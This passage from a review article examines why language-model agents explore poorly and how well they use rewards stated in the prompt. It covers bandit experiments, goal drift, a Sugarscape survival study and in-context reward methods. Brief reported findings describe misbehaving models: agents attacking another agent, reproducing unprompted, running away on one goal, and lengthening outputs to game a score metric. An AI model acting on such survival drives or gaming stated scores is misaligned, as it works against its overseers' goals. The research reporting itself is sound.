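Gemma2 2B chose the frequent button 96% of the time. The share was about 70% with ten or fewer repetitions and rose with more, while the entropy of the model's choices fell. Gemma2 27B chose the frequent button only 14% of the time and mostly chose the greedy button instead. It became less certain as the repetitions increased. Both models try too few buttons when they play for themselves, and this test suggests that the 2B model does so largely because it copies frequent choices, while the 27B model largely does so because it chooses greedily.

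Copying can also feed on itself. Each repeated press adds another example to the history, which makes the next repeat more likely.

The cause of frequency bias is less clear. Researchers had already found a similar "copycat" bias in small models trained to act by imitation. In their 2025 preprint, Schmied and colleagues concluded that frequency bias is an artefact of supervised pre-training. In the version published at ICLR 2026, they are more cautious and add limited model capability as a possible cause. The 27B model's result fits the later version better, because that model was also trained to predict text but showed little of the bias.

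### Whether the run is too short to explore

A simplified calculation shows when greed is sensible. In the conference version, Schmied and colleagues draw each button's true average from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose that one press reveals a button's average exactly, that the best known button is worth $m$, and that $h$ presses remain. Staying with the known button earns $hm$. Trying a new button once and then keeping the better of the two earns, on average,

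$$(h-1)\,[\,m\,\Phi(m) + \varphi(m)\,],$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative probability of the normal distribution. If the known button is worth 1, trying a new one pays when at least 14 presses remain. If it is worth 1.5, trying a new one pays only with at least 53 presses left.

The Gemma2 models stopped trying new buttons after about 10 of 50 presses. By then the 2B model had tried about four buttons, and the best of four is worth 1.03 on average, so with about 40 presses left it should have kept trying new ones. The larger models had tried six or seven, the best of which is worth about 1.3. At that point another try is worthwhile only if at least 30 presses remain, so they lost less by stopping. Real payoffs are noisy, so a single press is less informative, but the current favourite is also less certain.

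Some of this greed may be reasonable in a short run, but the short run doesn't explain it. An agent that tried few buttons only because time was short would try more in a longer run, yet the coverage of the 2B and 27B models stayed flat over 100 steps. GPT-4's lock-in also continued in the 500-round test by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, where it hurt its performance.

### Correct reasoning and greedy action

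A model may also know what to do but fail to do it, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap. To measure this gap, Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma2 27B to write down the UCB algorithm, calculate a value for every button and act on the result. The model played 64 bandits for 50 steps each and could use up to 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) per step. They counted a calculation as correct if it gave the highest value to the same button as the true UCB calculation, even if the numbers were slightly off. They used only the 27B model because the smaller ones struggled with the calculation and the required format.

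The main text reports that 87% of the calculations were correct, and that after a correct calculation the model took the greedy action 58% of the time and the optimal one 21%. The introduction gives 64% for the greedy action, in both the preprint and the conference version. The published breakdown of all steps explains the difference:

| Calculation | Greedy action | Optimal action | Other action |
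|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% |
| Incorrect | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The six cells add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so 58% is a share of all steps. Among steps with a correct calculation, 64% (58.1/90.3) are greedy and 24% are optimal, so the introduction has the right figure. In the cells, the share of correct calculations is 90%, while the appendix gives 89%.

An action counts as optimal if it has the highest UCB value of all the buttons, and as greedy if it has the highest value only among the buttons already tried. Once the model has tried every button, the two are the same, so a greedy action in this table means that the model passed over at least one untried button. This happened in 65% of all steps. In those steps the model did not need difficult arithmetic to find the right answer, because an untried button has an infinite UCB value.

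In one published example of the failure, after 11 presses, all of them blue or green, the model lists the other buttons with infinite values. It then writes that green has the highest value and presses green. It also gives green's average as 0.92, when the correct figure is 0.79. The error here is in the reasoning, because the model acts on its written conclusion, but that conclusion contradicts its own list. The scoring would not distinguish this from a failure to act on a correct conclusion, because it compares only the calculated values with the final choice.

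Schmied and colleagues strengthened the prompt, telling the model to prioritise untried actions and explaining that an infinite value is always better, but got similar results. The model is therefore unlikely to have simply misunderstood the task. In Park and colleagues' map test, by contrast, a one-sentence instruction to visit new cells helped GPT-4.1.

In smaller models, the main problem may be the calculation. *PaperGuide* (2026) used a three-option version of this test on Qwen2.5-7B. The model's reasoning was correct in 13.7% of steps, and it acted on correct reasoning 41.6% of the time. A version trained as a paper-reading agent reached 16.5% and 50.3%. Choosing at random among three options would give the right action a third of the time, so both models had a wide gap between reasoning and action. But their reasoning was so rarely correct that acting on it more often would have improved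 only a small share of steps.

### From belief to action

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the step from information to action without relying on what the model wrote. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to collect a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. The model saw the whole map at every step. They trained classifiers to read the model's belief about the current state from its internal activations, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each state.

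The belief-action gap is the value that the model loses by not taking the best action according to its own beliefs:

$$R_t = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s}\,[g(T(s,a'))] - \mathbb{E}_{s}\,[g(T(s,a_t))].$$

Here $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$ in state $s$, $g$ is the inferred value of a state, and the average is over the states the model may believe it is in. The average gap was 0.467 when Okcu and colleagues forced the model to act before it reasoned, and 0.268 after it reasoned. The classifiers' estimate of the state became less precise during reasoning, so the improvement did not come from more precise knowledge of the map.

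These values are rough. With four actions to choose from, the inferred preferences predicted only 29% of actions before reasoning and 45% after it. Some of the apparent gap may therefore come from poor estimates of what the model valued. Clearer evidence comes from three failures in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and still walked into it.

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose an action. Its preferred action typically settled about halfway through the text, a median of 523 tokens before the model stated it. When they transplanted reasoning from one decision into another, the forced action followed the transplanted text. So the reasoning steers the action, which is consistent with the Gemma2 example, where the model reached a mistaken conclusion and pressed accordingly.

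### Intending to explore and staying close

In a different kind of task, frontier models carry out their plans to explore but still explore little. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), five models, including GPT-5.4, chose batches of experiments on proteins, chemical reactions and catalysts, and looked up the results in seven existing datasets. The models discussed exploring in 92% of the reasoning texts, and their choices generally matched the options their reasoning favoured.

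Yet the models chose experiments close to those already in the prompt. Akke and colleagues measured this by counting how many components of each new proposal differed from earlier ones. Of the statistical methods they tested for comparison, only directed evolution, which changes one component of the best candidate so far, stayed as close to past experiments. How strongly a model said it intended to explore did not correlate with how novel its choices were. Turning reasoning on made the clustering worse.

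When Akke and colleagues removed the history from the prompt, exploration recovered, which suggests that the context was the cause. They describe the fault as a lack of competence rather than a gap between intention and action. A statistical tool that reported each candidate's uncertainty helped only partly.

This account and the knowing-doing gap may both be right, because the tasks differ. In a bandit, the prompt lists every untried button and the model only has to name one, whereas in these experiments it must create a new candidate, which it seems to do by making small changes to what it has just read. In a bandit, the model also needs the past payoffs, so removing the history helps only if a summary or a tool supplies them.

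Prior knowledge could also explain low exploration. *Semantic Bandits* reports that models explore less when the options have informative names. This improves results when the names match the payoffs and severely harms them when they don't. In Akke and colleagues' tests, however, the models overreacted to new results instead of keeping their earlier beliefs, even with the chemical names removed. Prior knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain the clustering in those tests.

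### When a program does the exploring

If a model explores badly but chooses well, a program can do the exploring for it. In the try-all test, Schmied and colleagues have a program press every button once at the start of each run. With each press, the program adds a stock line of reasoning, which states that the action is still untried. The model makes all later choices itself.

In their preprint, Schmied and colleagues report that this produced the largest improvement of all the exploration methods they tried, for every model size, and that Gemma2 27B almost closed the gap to UCB. They conclude that models can choose suitable actions once they have enough information, so the fault lies in exploration.

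The evidence that the model chooses well is weaker than it looks. A program could press each of ten buttons once and then always press the one that gave the highest reward. At the paper's medium noise level, its expected regret over 50 presses would be about 33, compared with 77 for random play. Trying every button once therefore accounts for much of the reduction in regret, even if the agent learns nothing afterwards. The try-all test also cannot show whether the model would return to a button that gave a poor first reward by bad luck. The greedy rule in the earlier two-option example often fails to return in that situation.

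Harris and Slivkins tested choosing separately and found that it can also fail in harder problems. The try-all result supports the narrower claim that in a small bandit, most of Gemma2's avoidable loss comes from buttons it never presses.

### Whether a missing reward is the cause

The bandit prompts list every payoff, so a score missing from the prompt cannot explain the greedy behaviour there. The cause could still be a reward missing from training, since a model that has only learned to predict text has never been rewarded for exploring.

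Schmied and colleagues tested this with records of UCB playing bandits. Each dataset contained 32,000 runs of 50 steps, or 1.6 million decisions. One version contained only UCB's actions, and the other also included the calculation behind each action. In one example, UCB has tried blue, green and red, with green far ahead. The record includes the fact that some buttons are still untried, and it ends with UCB pressing yellow.

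They then fine-tuned the model to predict these records. The training loss was cross-entropy, the standard loss for imitation, which has no reward term. The payoffs appeared only in the histories the model read. Both versions brought regret to about UCB's level.

Imitating an expert that explores is therefore enough to remove greed in this task, without a reward in training. This also counts against the idea that imitation can never teach a model to seek information, because the training used the same kind of objective as pre-training and changed only the examples. It is more plausible that imitation leads to greed because ordinary training text contains too few examples of someone giving up a good option to learn about another. The experiment doesn't prove this, since training on such examples could remove greed even if their scarcity didn't cause it.

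The model that learned from actions alone wrote no calculations, yet it matched UCB as closely as the model that wrote them. An agent can therefore explore well without writing out its reasons, while Gemma2 27B could write out the values and still not use them.

Examples in the prompt may create the same bias as examples in training. Kim and Hwang (2025) argue in *CoEx* that demonstrations of successful runs lead agents to repeat known actions instead of exploring. They use this argument to motivate an agent that plans exploration as a separate subgoal.

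Imitation has worked less well outside bandits. Engländer and colleagues could not use it to make agents act on planted solutions more often. UCB is a complete rule for exploring a bandit, but nobody has an equally simple rule for exploring a software project. Where there is no such expert to imitate, a reward can still reinforce useful exploration without a demonstration.

### Drift towards one goal in long tasks

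Some agents fail only after a long period of sensible behaviour. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, on four simple management tasks. Each model had ten runs of 100 steps. In one task, the agent keeps two quantities near their targets as they randomly rise and fall. In another, it divides up to ten units per step between two goals, and each further unit adds less reward as that goal's total grows.

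At every step, the prompt gave the models the state, the full history and the rewards as text. Each goal had its own reward, and the prompt never gave a total. *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* (Pihlakas, 2025) describes the drift as arising with "zero explicit reward signal", but the same sentence mentions rewards that turned negative and were ignored by the model. The tests therefore show a failure that occurred with explicit rewards in the prompt. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) lists how models behave without rewards as an open question.

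The models often handled both goals well at first. In one run of the two-quantity task, GPT-4o mini began to oversupply one quantity at step 8. From step 31, it increased the amount by 5 almost every time it supplied that quantity, and at step 99 it supplied 325 units. The quantity was then almost 11,000 above its target of 100. Under the published reward formula, that step earned 325 points for the supply and lost about 110,000 to the penalty.

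Greed cannot explain a case like this, and the task of dividing units shows why even more clearly. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all ten units to the same goal from step 11 to the end. Its last ten units earned

$$\log_{1.01}(1076/1066) \approx 0.94$$

points, while the neglected goal would have paid about 6.3 for them. The unequal totals also cost 460 points in that step. An agent that simply took the best immediate reward would have switched. Pihlakas and Kuriakose likewise regard the greed that Schmied and colleagues describe as unrelated to their results, but they see frequency bias as consistent with them.

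Pihlakas and colleagues report no overall failure rate, so the tests cannot show how common the drift is. Both models mostly succeeded with a single quantity to control. With two, they often failed, though some runs stayed on course to the end. Pihlakas and colleagues report that a model usually did not recover once it had started to pursue one goal. Hinting to the models that balancing the goals was beneficial improved performance but did not prevent every failure. In one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini gave everything to one goal from step 6 onwards. The tests show that the drift can happen, but they covered two older models with ten runs each, so they provide little evidence about current models.

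Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several causes. The models may continue the pattern of their own recent actions, or fall back on maximising one number when uncertain. Training that adds rewards together may also favour pursuing a single goal. A tendency to continue patterns would predict supplies that grow by 5 each time, whereas a plain count of past actions would not. To separate some of these explanations, Pihlakas proposes showing the model only the latest state, which contains everything it needs for a good decision. If the drift stopped, the history would be the likely cause. If it continued, the model would be pushing one quantity further without any pattern to copy.

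### From symptom to remedy

Raising the temperature does not address the cause of the behaviour. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that changing the temperature, or the related top-p setting that limits sampling to the likeliest outputs, mainly alters how the behaviour looks. The models still learn slowly and choose rigidly, and the added noise may produce badly formatted answers instead of useful exploration.

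Of the remedies in the table, fine-tuning on UCB records and the try-all procedure have direct support from bandit experiments, while summarising the history to reduce copying is only inferred from the cause of the behaviour.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a frequent action although the prompt shows a better one | Frequency bias | Replace the raw history with counts and averages; use a larger model; train on task reward |
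| Stops trying new options early, but chooses well after a program has tried them all | Too little exploration | Keep the program's opening round; fine-tune on an exploring expert; add an exploration bonus |
| Calculates that an untried option is best, then picks a familiar one | Knowing-doing gap | Let a program act on the calculated values; fine-tune on an exploring expert |
| Plans to explore, but proposes small changes to past attempts | Over-reliance on the context | Remove the raw history and supply results and uncertainties through a tool |
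| Explores less when the options have meaningful names | Prior associations with the names | Use neutral names if the associations are misleading |
| Balances several goals, then pursues only one | Not established; possibly continuation of its own pattern | Add a reminder to balance; test a shorter history |
| Stays with a good option when few steps remain | A sensible response to a short run | None needed; lengthen the test before diagnosing a fault |

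## Stating rewards in the prompt

The easiest way to give an agent a reward is to print a score in its prompt. This requires no training, so it can be done even with models whose weights are not public. But the score helps only if the model uses it, and the two most direct studies disagree on whether models do.

### Agents without a stated objective

Agents can act purposefully even without a goal in the prompt. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed eight language models in a grid world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of creatures competing for food. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay put and 150 to reproduce. It gains 50 units from a piece of food and dies if it runs out of energy. The researchers explain these rules in the prompt and ask the agent what it wants to do next.

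All the models looked for food, and they travelled long distances more often than a random walk would. GPT-4.1 reached almost 3,000 units in 200 steps, equivalent to about 60 pieces of food. GPT-4o mini agents also reproduced, although the prompt contained no instruction to do so. Once food was plentiful and the population had reached its limit, GPT-4.1 mini agents mostly stayed where they were, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

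It is hard to call either behaviour a mistake when the agent has no goal. In one published example, an agent has 343 units of energy and can see ten pieces of food, the nearest two moves away. Its notes from the last three steps are almost identical. It writes that it can now focus on gathering resources, but then stays put. If the goal were to collect energy, staying put would be a plain error, because two moves would cost 4 units and gain 50.

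The prompt included the agent's energy at every step and a rule that running out meant death, which together were close to a score. The agents may have inferred a goal from them. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models learned survival habits from human writing during pre-training. Running the agents without the energy reading and the rule about death would help to separate the two explanations.

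Small changes to the prompt had large effects. When two starving agents stood next to each other, GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials. The rate fell to 16.7% when the prompt added that the agent was a player in a simulation game. The published rates are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials each, so they are rough. A stated task also steered the agents, but other parts of the prompt could weaken its effect. GPT-4o complied every time when told to fetch treasure along a safe path, but in only a third of trials when the path crossed lethal poison. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 still complied every time when the path was poisoned.

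### Showing each attempt with its score

*Reward Is Enough* gives the model explicit scores and has it repeat the same task many times:

1. The model reads the task and makes an attempt.
2. A reward function scores the attempt, or each step of it. The score can come from the environment, from a separate program or from the same model acting as a judge.
3. A program stores the attempt and puts the word "Reward" in front of each score.
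4. The next prompt contains all the stored attempts, good and bad, together with the task and an instruction.
5. In even-numbered rounds, the instruction is to explore by giving a response that differs completely from all earlier ones. In odd-numbered rounds, it is to exploit the earlier attempts by giving a response that can earn a higher reward.

In another version, the model decides in each round whether to explore or exploit. Neither version sorts the attempts or removes the bad ones.

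One of the test tasks is the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. A published prompt contains three scored attempts at the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. In the best one, the model calculates 9 + 10 = 19 and 19 − 13 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6. Both steps earn 3 points, the highest mark. The model then adds 4 and 6 instead of multiplying them, and that step earns 0. The scores show that the error is in the last step, so the next attempt can keep the first two.

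GPT-4.1 both solved the puzzles and judged the steps, so the scores contained no information from outside the model. According to the paper, the scores could still help because judging an answer is easier than producing one.

### Results by task

The table compares the procedure with three alternatives. Best-of-N makes independent attempts and keeps the best. Self-Refine has the model criticise and revise its own answer. In Reflexion, the model writes a reflection on each attempt and reads its recent reflections before the next attempt. ScienceWorld is a text-based simulation of school science experiments, with a maximum score of 100.

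| Method | Game of 24, problems solved | ScienceWorld, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 49% | 75 |
| Reflexion | 44% | 74 |
| Self-Refine | 47% | 83 |
| Scored history, alternating instructions | 90% | 88 |
| Scored history, model chooses | 84% | 87 |

Both columns use the best result so far, so a Game of 24 problem counts as solved if any of 50 attempts solved it. This measure favours methods that vary their attempts. It cannot explain the scored history's advantage in creative writing, where the model had to write four coherent paragraphs, each ending with a given sentence. That comparison used the 50th attempt for the scored history and Self-Refine, but the highest-scoring of 50 attempts for Reflexion and Best-of-N. An automated judge preferred the scored-history passages to Reflexion's in 59.5% of comparisons, to Self-Refine's in 86.3% and to Best-of-N's in 93.8%.

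The gains were smaller when a model already reasoned at length. On AIME, a US school mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning solved 22.5% of problems on its own, 43.3% with Self-Refine and 46.7% with a scored history. With extended reasoning, it solved 83.3% with Self-Refine and 80.0% with a scored history.

Two ScienceWorld attempts show how a scored history can lead an agent to copy only part of an earlier attempt. The agent has to change the state of water. In the first attempt, it earns 3 points for going to the bathroom, 66 for focusing on the water there and 2 for turning on the stove. The next attempt starts with the first two of these actions, which earned most of the points. The agent later tries to turn on the stove without first going to the kitchen, so the action fails. It ends with 69 points, two fewer than before.

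The most direct evidence that a model can learn something new from scores comes from a task it could not have done from memory. GPT-4.1 mini had to write abstracts for 30 papers published after its training data ended, given their titles. The score was the share of the real abstract's wording that the model reproduced. The best of 1,024 independent attempts averaged 0.44, and Reflexion reached 0.46. With a scored history, the model reached 0.59 over 200 rounds. Some of this gain may come from writing longer abstracts, a mild form of gaming the stated score, because the measure does not penalise extra words.

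### Removing parts of the procedure

*Reward Is Enough* also tested reduced versions of the procedure:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Always exploit, with scores | About as good as the full procedure |
| All scores set to zero | Worse |
| Only the last three attempts in the prompt | Worse |
| Always explore, without scores | Much worse |

The paper plots these results as curves without listing the values, so the ranking is clearer than the size of each loss. In a related test of history length, Qwen3-32B solved 40.0%, 43.3% and 46.7% of AIME problems with room for about 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, respectively. If the test had 30 problems, as these percentages suggest, the model solved one more with each doubling.

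The first row is surprising because the agent did well without the instruction to explore. Asking for a higher reward seems to have been enough to make it vary its attempts. The last row is harder to interpret because it removes both the scores and the instruction to improve on earlier attempts. Setting every score to zero also differs from removing the scores, since it labels every attempt a failure.

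Measurements of the model's attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier text affects the next word, confirm that the model responds to the scores. The paper gave Qwen3-32B prompts that differed only in their scores and checked how 2,048 heads responded. In 597 of them, attention to an attempt was correlated with its score, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Of the 597, 249 attended more to high-scoring attempts and 348 to low-scoring ones. These correlations do not show that the scores improved the answers.

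### Replacing the true scores

Kwon and colleagues studied a simpler procedure. Their prompt contains the task, a short instruction and the raw past attempts, each with one score. They tested it on ScienceWorld and two sets of Python problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the score is the share of unit tests a program passes. Their abstract mentions four benchmarks, but the experiments cover only these three.

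In the main test, Qwen3.5-9B made 50 attempts at each programming problem and 10 at each ScienceWorld task, with 40 tasks from each benchmark. Kwon and colleagues compared four ways of labelling the attempts:

- The true score.
- A flipped score, $r_{\max} + r_{\min} - r$, which gives the best attempt the lowest score.
- A random score, drawn from the real ones.
- No score.

All four versions clearly beat a model without any history, and their learning curves stayed close together. Flipped scores did slightly worse than true ones on the programming problems. After the last round, true scores were ahead of random ones by 0.028 on MBPP+ and 0.005 on HumanEval+ (both on a scale from 0 to 1), but behind them by 0.76 points in ScienceWorld. None of these differences was statistically significant.

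The test could have missed a moderate benefit, however. On HumanEval+, the share of tests passed was 3.7 percentage points higher with true scores than with no scores, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −5.6 to 13.0 points. Kwon and colleagues also looked at individual tasks and found that up to half of the improvement on MBPP+ depended on the scores.

When each version builds its own history, the prompts soon differ in their attempts as well as their scores. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran a second test with a fixed history of five attempts per task. They tested six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on 30 problems from each programming benchmark, for a total of 360 task-model pairs.

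| Result with true scores | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement over no history | 213 | 59.2% |
| Improvement, but random or flipped scores did at least as well | 133 | 36.9% |
| Improvement, and better than both random and flipped scores | 14 | 3.9% |

Only the 14 pairs in the last row count as reward-sensitive, but this number is a poor guide to the size of the effect. If the scores made no difference and no two versions ever tied, true scores would still come first of the three by luck at least a third of the time, so at least 49 of the 147 improved pairs would look reward-sensitive. The actual number is far lower, so ties were probably common, for example where every version solved the problem. A tied pair does not count as reward-sensitive, even though the problem may only have been too easy to show a difference.

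### Copying the attempts in the prompt

Kwon and colleagues then measured how often a model replays an earlier attempt, meaning it writes a program with the same structure. For each problem, they showed Qwen3.5-9B ten earlier attempts and collected 500 new answers per condition. The "any" column counts matches with any of the ten attempts, and the other two columns count matches with the highest- and lowest-scoring attempts.

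| Contents of the prompt | Any | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 16.3% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Attempts without scores | 34.3% | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| Attempts with true scores | 30.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Attempts with all scores set to zero | 27% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| True scores and an instruction not to repeat | 30% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| True scores and a short chain of thought | 28% | 5.7% | 1.3% |
| Written reflections only | 12% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
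| Written reflections and attempts | 18% | 3.0% | 1.4% |

Showing the model previous attempts more than doubled the replay rate. When the attempts had no scores, copying of the worst attempt increased more than copying of the best. Adding true scores shifted some of the copying from the worst attempt to the best. Telling the model to try a meaningfully different direction barely reduced the copying. Replacing the attempts with reflections on what had gone wrong removed the extra copying, and adding the reflections to the attempts removed most of it.

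An attempt's position in the history and its number of copies affected how often it was replayed more than the scores did. Moving the best attempt to the end of the history raised its replay rate from 3.0% to 13.2%, or 14.9% according to the appendix. Adding five more copies raised it to 22.8%, which is consistent with the frequency bias in bandits.

Kwon and colleagues also measured how much an attempt's presence raises its own probability:

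$$\Delta = \log \pi(\tau \mid q, M) - \log \pi(\tau \mid q, M \setminus \{\tau\}).$$

Here $\tau$ is the attempt, $q$ the task and $M$ the history, and both terms are averages per token. For the worst attempt without scores, $\Delta$ was 0.416, so showing the attempt made each of its tokens about 1.5 times as likely on average. A true low score reduced $\Delta$ to 0.360, and a false high score raised it to 0.474. The scores therefore shifted $\Delta$ by at most 0.058, about 14% of 0.416, and Kwon and colleagues conclude from this that the score matters much less than the attempt itself.

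Both shifts are measured relative to an attempt shown without a score. Changing the label from bad to good moves $\Delta$ by 0.114, or 27% of the effect of showing the attempt. The score still has less influence than the attempt, but the 14% figure understates how sensitive the model is to the score.

### Why the two results differ

The two papers differ more on how much scores improve the answers than on whether models read the scores. Neither experiment replicates the other, and their procedures differ in several ways that could affect the result.

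In the Game of 24 and ScienceWorld, *Reward Is Enough* puts scores beside individual steps, so the model can see which steps earned points, but Kwon and colleagues give only a single total for each attempt. From a total of 69 in the water task, a model could not tell that one action earned 66 of those points.

The models also had different amounts of room to reason. In ScienceWorld, Kwon and colleagues ask for "exactly one valid action and no explanation" and limit the output to 32 tokens. For programming, they ask for code only. *Reward Is Enough* has the model work through the Game of 24 step by step. The replay table suggests that reasoning matters. Qwen3.5-9B replayed the best attempt more than four times as often as the worst when it used a short chain of thought, but almost equally often without one. However, GPT-5 mini used a medium level of reasoning in the fixed-history test, and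 only 2 of its 60 problems were reward-sensitive. Ties may have hidden some of the effect, but reasoning is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement.

The format of the score matters too. Kwon and colleagues repeated the ScienceWorld test with four verbal labels, from "failure" to "success". Performance was worse with flipped labels than with true ones, whereas the results for flipped and true numbers had been hard to tell apart.

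The agents also scored very differently in ScienceWorld, which deducts 100 points for some serious mistakes. Kwon and colleagues' agent averaged about −42 with its own past attempts in the prompt, so at least four in ten of its runs must have ended in that penalty. The agent in *Reward Is Enough* reached 88, although this is the best of several attempts rather than an average. An agent that seldom completes any part of a task has few good attempts to learn from.

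The two papers also used different models. *Reward Is Enough* mainly tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B, with some tests on Llama 4 Maverick and Phi-4. Kwon and colleagues tested open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and small or mid-range commercial models. They state that models above 100 billion parameters remain untested. Their main conclusions apply only to raw histories, not summarised memory, although they ran a few tests with written reflections.

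The controls in Kwon and colleagues' study are stronger because they change only the scores. They show that much of what looks like learning from rewards can come from the past attempts instead. *Reward Is Enough* compared its procedure with zeroed and missing scores, but not with flipped or random ones. Still, its abstract-writing test makes it likely that scores help when the model cannot judge its own attempts.

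### Choosing which attempts to show

An earlier study, *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024), supports this explanation. In it, models sorted short texts into categories. On one test, Banking77, the model matched customer questions to 77 types of banking request without seeing a list of the types. After each guess, the prompt stated in words whether the guess was right. Each round used a new question, so the model could not succeed by repeating an old answer to the same question.

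When the prompt included the whole history, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Banking77 fell from 17.2% to 10.4%. Monea and colleagues then kept only the correct guesses and included each with a probability of 10%, choosing a new random subset for every question. Llama's accuracy rose to 66.0%, and Qwen2.5-7B's improved from 6.2% to 72.2%.

The random subset encourages exploration. Language models often answer differently when the examples in the prompt change, so a new subset can lead the model to try a different category. Over 10,000 questions, Llama made 5,806 mistakes when the prompt contained all its correct guesses and 4,613 with the 10% subset. A 1% subset left too few examples, and mistakes rose to 6,841.

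The next table shows Llama's final accuracy with random subsets and different kinds of feedback. CLINC150 is a similar test with 150 categories.

| Feedback on the guesses in the prompt | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before any history | 17.2% | 24.6% |
| Correct guesses only | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| All guesses, true feedback | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| All guesses, inverted feedback | 28.2% | 44.8% |
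| All guesses, no feedback | 30.8% | 38.8% |

Monea and colleagues describe the gains without feedback as negligible, but the table shows an increase of about 14 percentage points on both tests. Past guesses therefore helped on their own, as Kwon and colleagues found, though true feedback slightly more than doubled the gain.

When Monea and colleagues replaced the category names with meaningless codes, the models learned nothing without feedback. With feedback on its guesses, Llama's accuracy on the coded version of CLINC150 rose from 0.8% to 27.6%, using a method that kept only correct guesses and did not take random subsets. A model can guess which questions belong to a category from a name such as "change pin", but with a code it can find out only from feedback. It also has only feedback to learn from in button-pressing tasks.

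The largest gains came from removing the wrong guesses from the prompt. Every remaining guess has the same positive feedback, so the model has no good and bad scores to compare. Instead, a program uses the scores to decide what the model reads. Kwon and colleagues likewise found that showing the highest-scoring attempts worked better than showing the lowest-scoring ones. Filtering is useful when a model copies its history anyway, but keeping only successes also hides which options have failed.

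These results come from small 2024 models on single-step tasks, so they don't show how well current agents learn from feedback in longer tasks. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, generally reached higher accuracy.

### Raw histories and condensed rules

Long histories take a lot of compute to process, so many agents store short lessons instead. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow such lessons. The researchers altered either the raw records of past successes or the condensed rules drawn from past attempts, using four memory systems with 13 models in nine environments.

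Emptying the raw records or replacing them with records of unrelated tasks sharply reduced performance on most tasks. Corrupting the rules, replacing them with irrelevant ones or filling their space with meaningless symbols usually had little effect. This was also true of larger models, which write better rules for themselves.

The agents might have ignored the rules because the raw records were more useful. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested ReasoningBank, a system that stores only condensed lessons, on web tasks. Removing the lessons reduced the success rate, but replacing them with meaningless symbols had little effect. Some of the benefit apparently came from having any block of text in that position.

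Zhao and colleagues suggest three reasons. First, many rules are too vague to guide a particular action. Second, when the researchers measured how strongly each part of the prompt affected the output, they found that the models gave most weight to the current attempt. Third, some tasks require no past experience because the model already knows enough. On 100 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, Qwen3-32B answered 62 correctly with its normal memory and 63 to 65 with altered records or rules.

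Rules can also do harm. When Qwen3-32B failed web tasks with the lessons that it had completed without them, the most common problem was that the lessons distracted it from the user's request, which accounted for 62% to 79% of these failures, depending on the website.

Kwon and colleagues found that written reflections remove copying, but a model that ignored the reflections would also stop copying, so this result doesn't show that the model uses them. One way to check is to replace the reflections with ones on another task. If the answers stay the same, the model is probably not using the reflections' content.

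The summaries that helped in bandits and on Park and colleagues' maps listed facts about the current task, whereas the condensed rules in Zhao and colleagues' study were mostly general advice from other tasks. The results are therefore not evidence against those summaries.

### A four-way control for stated rewards

Anyone with access to a model can test whether it uses the scores in its prompt:

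1. Choose tasks that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. For each task, collect five to ten attempts without any history, and keep sets whose scores differ.
2. Make four copies of each history. Leave the true scores in one copy, flip them in another, shuffle them between attempts in another, and delete them from the last.
3. Keep the order of the attempts, the instructions, the temperature and the reasoning setting the same in all four copies.
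4. Collect new answers with each copy and also without any history. Score all the answers with the true reward function.
5. Compare the versions task by task, and report the size of the differences with confidence intervals.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| True scores do best and flipped scores do worst | The model uses the scores |
| All four versions are similar and beat no history | Past attempts help, and the scores add little |
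| True, flipped and shuffled scores all beat no scores | The presence of scores helps, but their values do not matter |
| All four versions do worse than no history | The model copies poor attempts or the history distracts it |

If the model succeeds about half the time, the test needs roughly 390 independent answers per version to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Spreading these answers over many tasks is better than collecting hundreds for a few.

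Keeping the history fixed isolates the effect of the scores in one round, but a small preference for better attempts could build up over 50 rounds. A tester who finds a small effect should therefore repeat the comparison and let each version build its own history.

In a bandit, the tester should also record action coverage. The five-button example had payoffs from −0.5 to 0.5, so flipping them reverses every sign, and red now shows −0.5 while orange shows 0.5. A greedy model that reads the scores will switch from red to orange. This switch shows that the model uses the rewards, but it still hasn't tried yellow.

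## Training the agent on task reward

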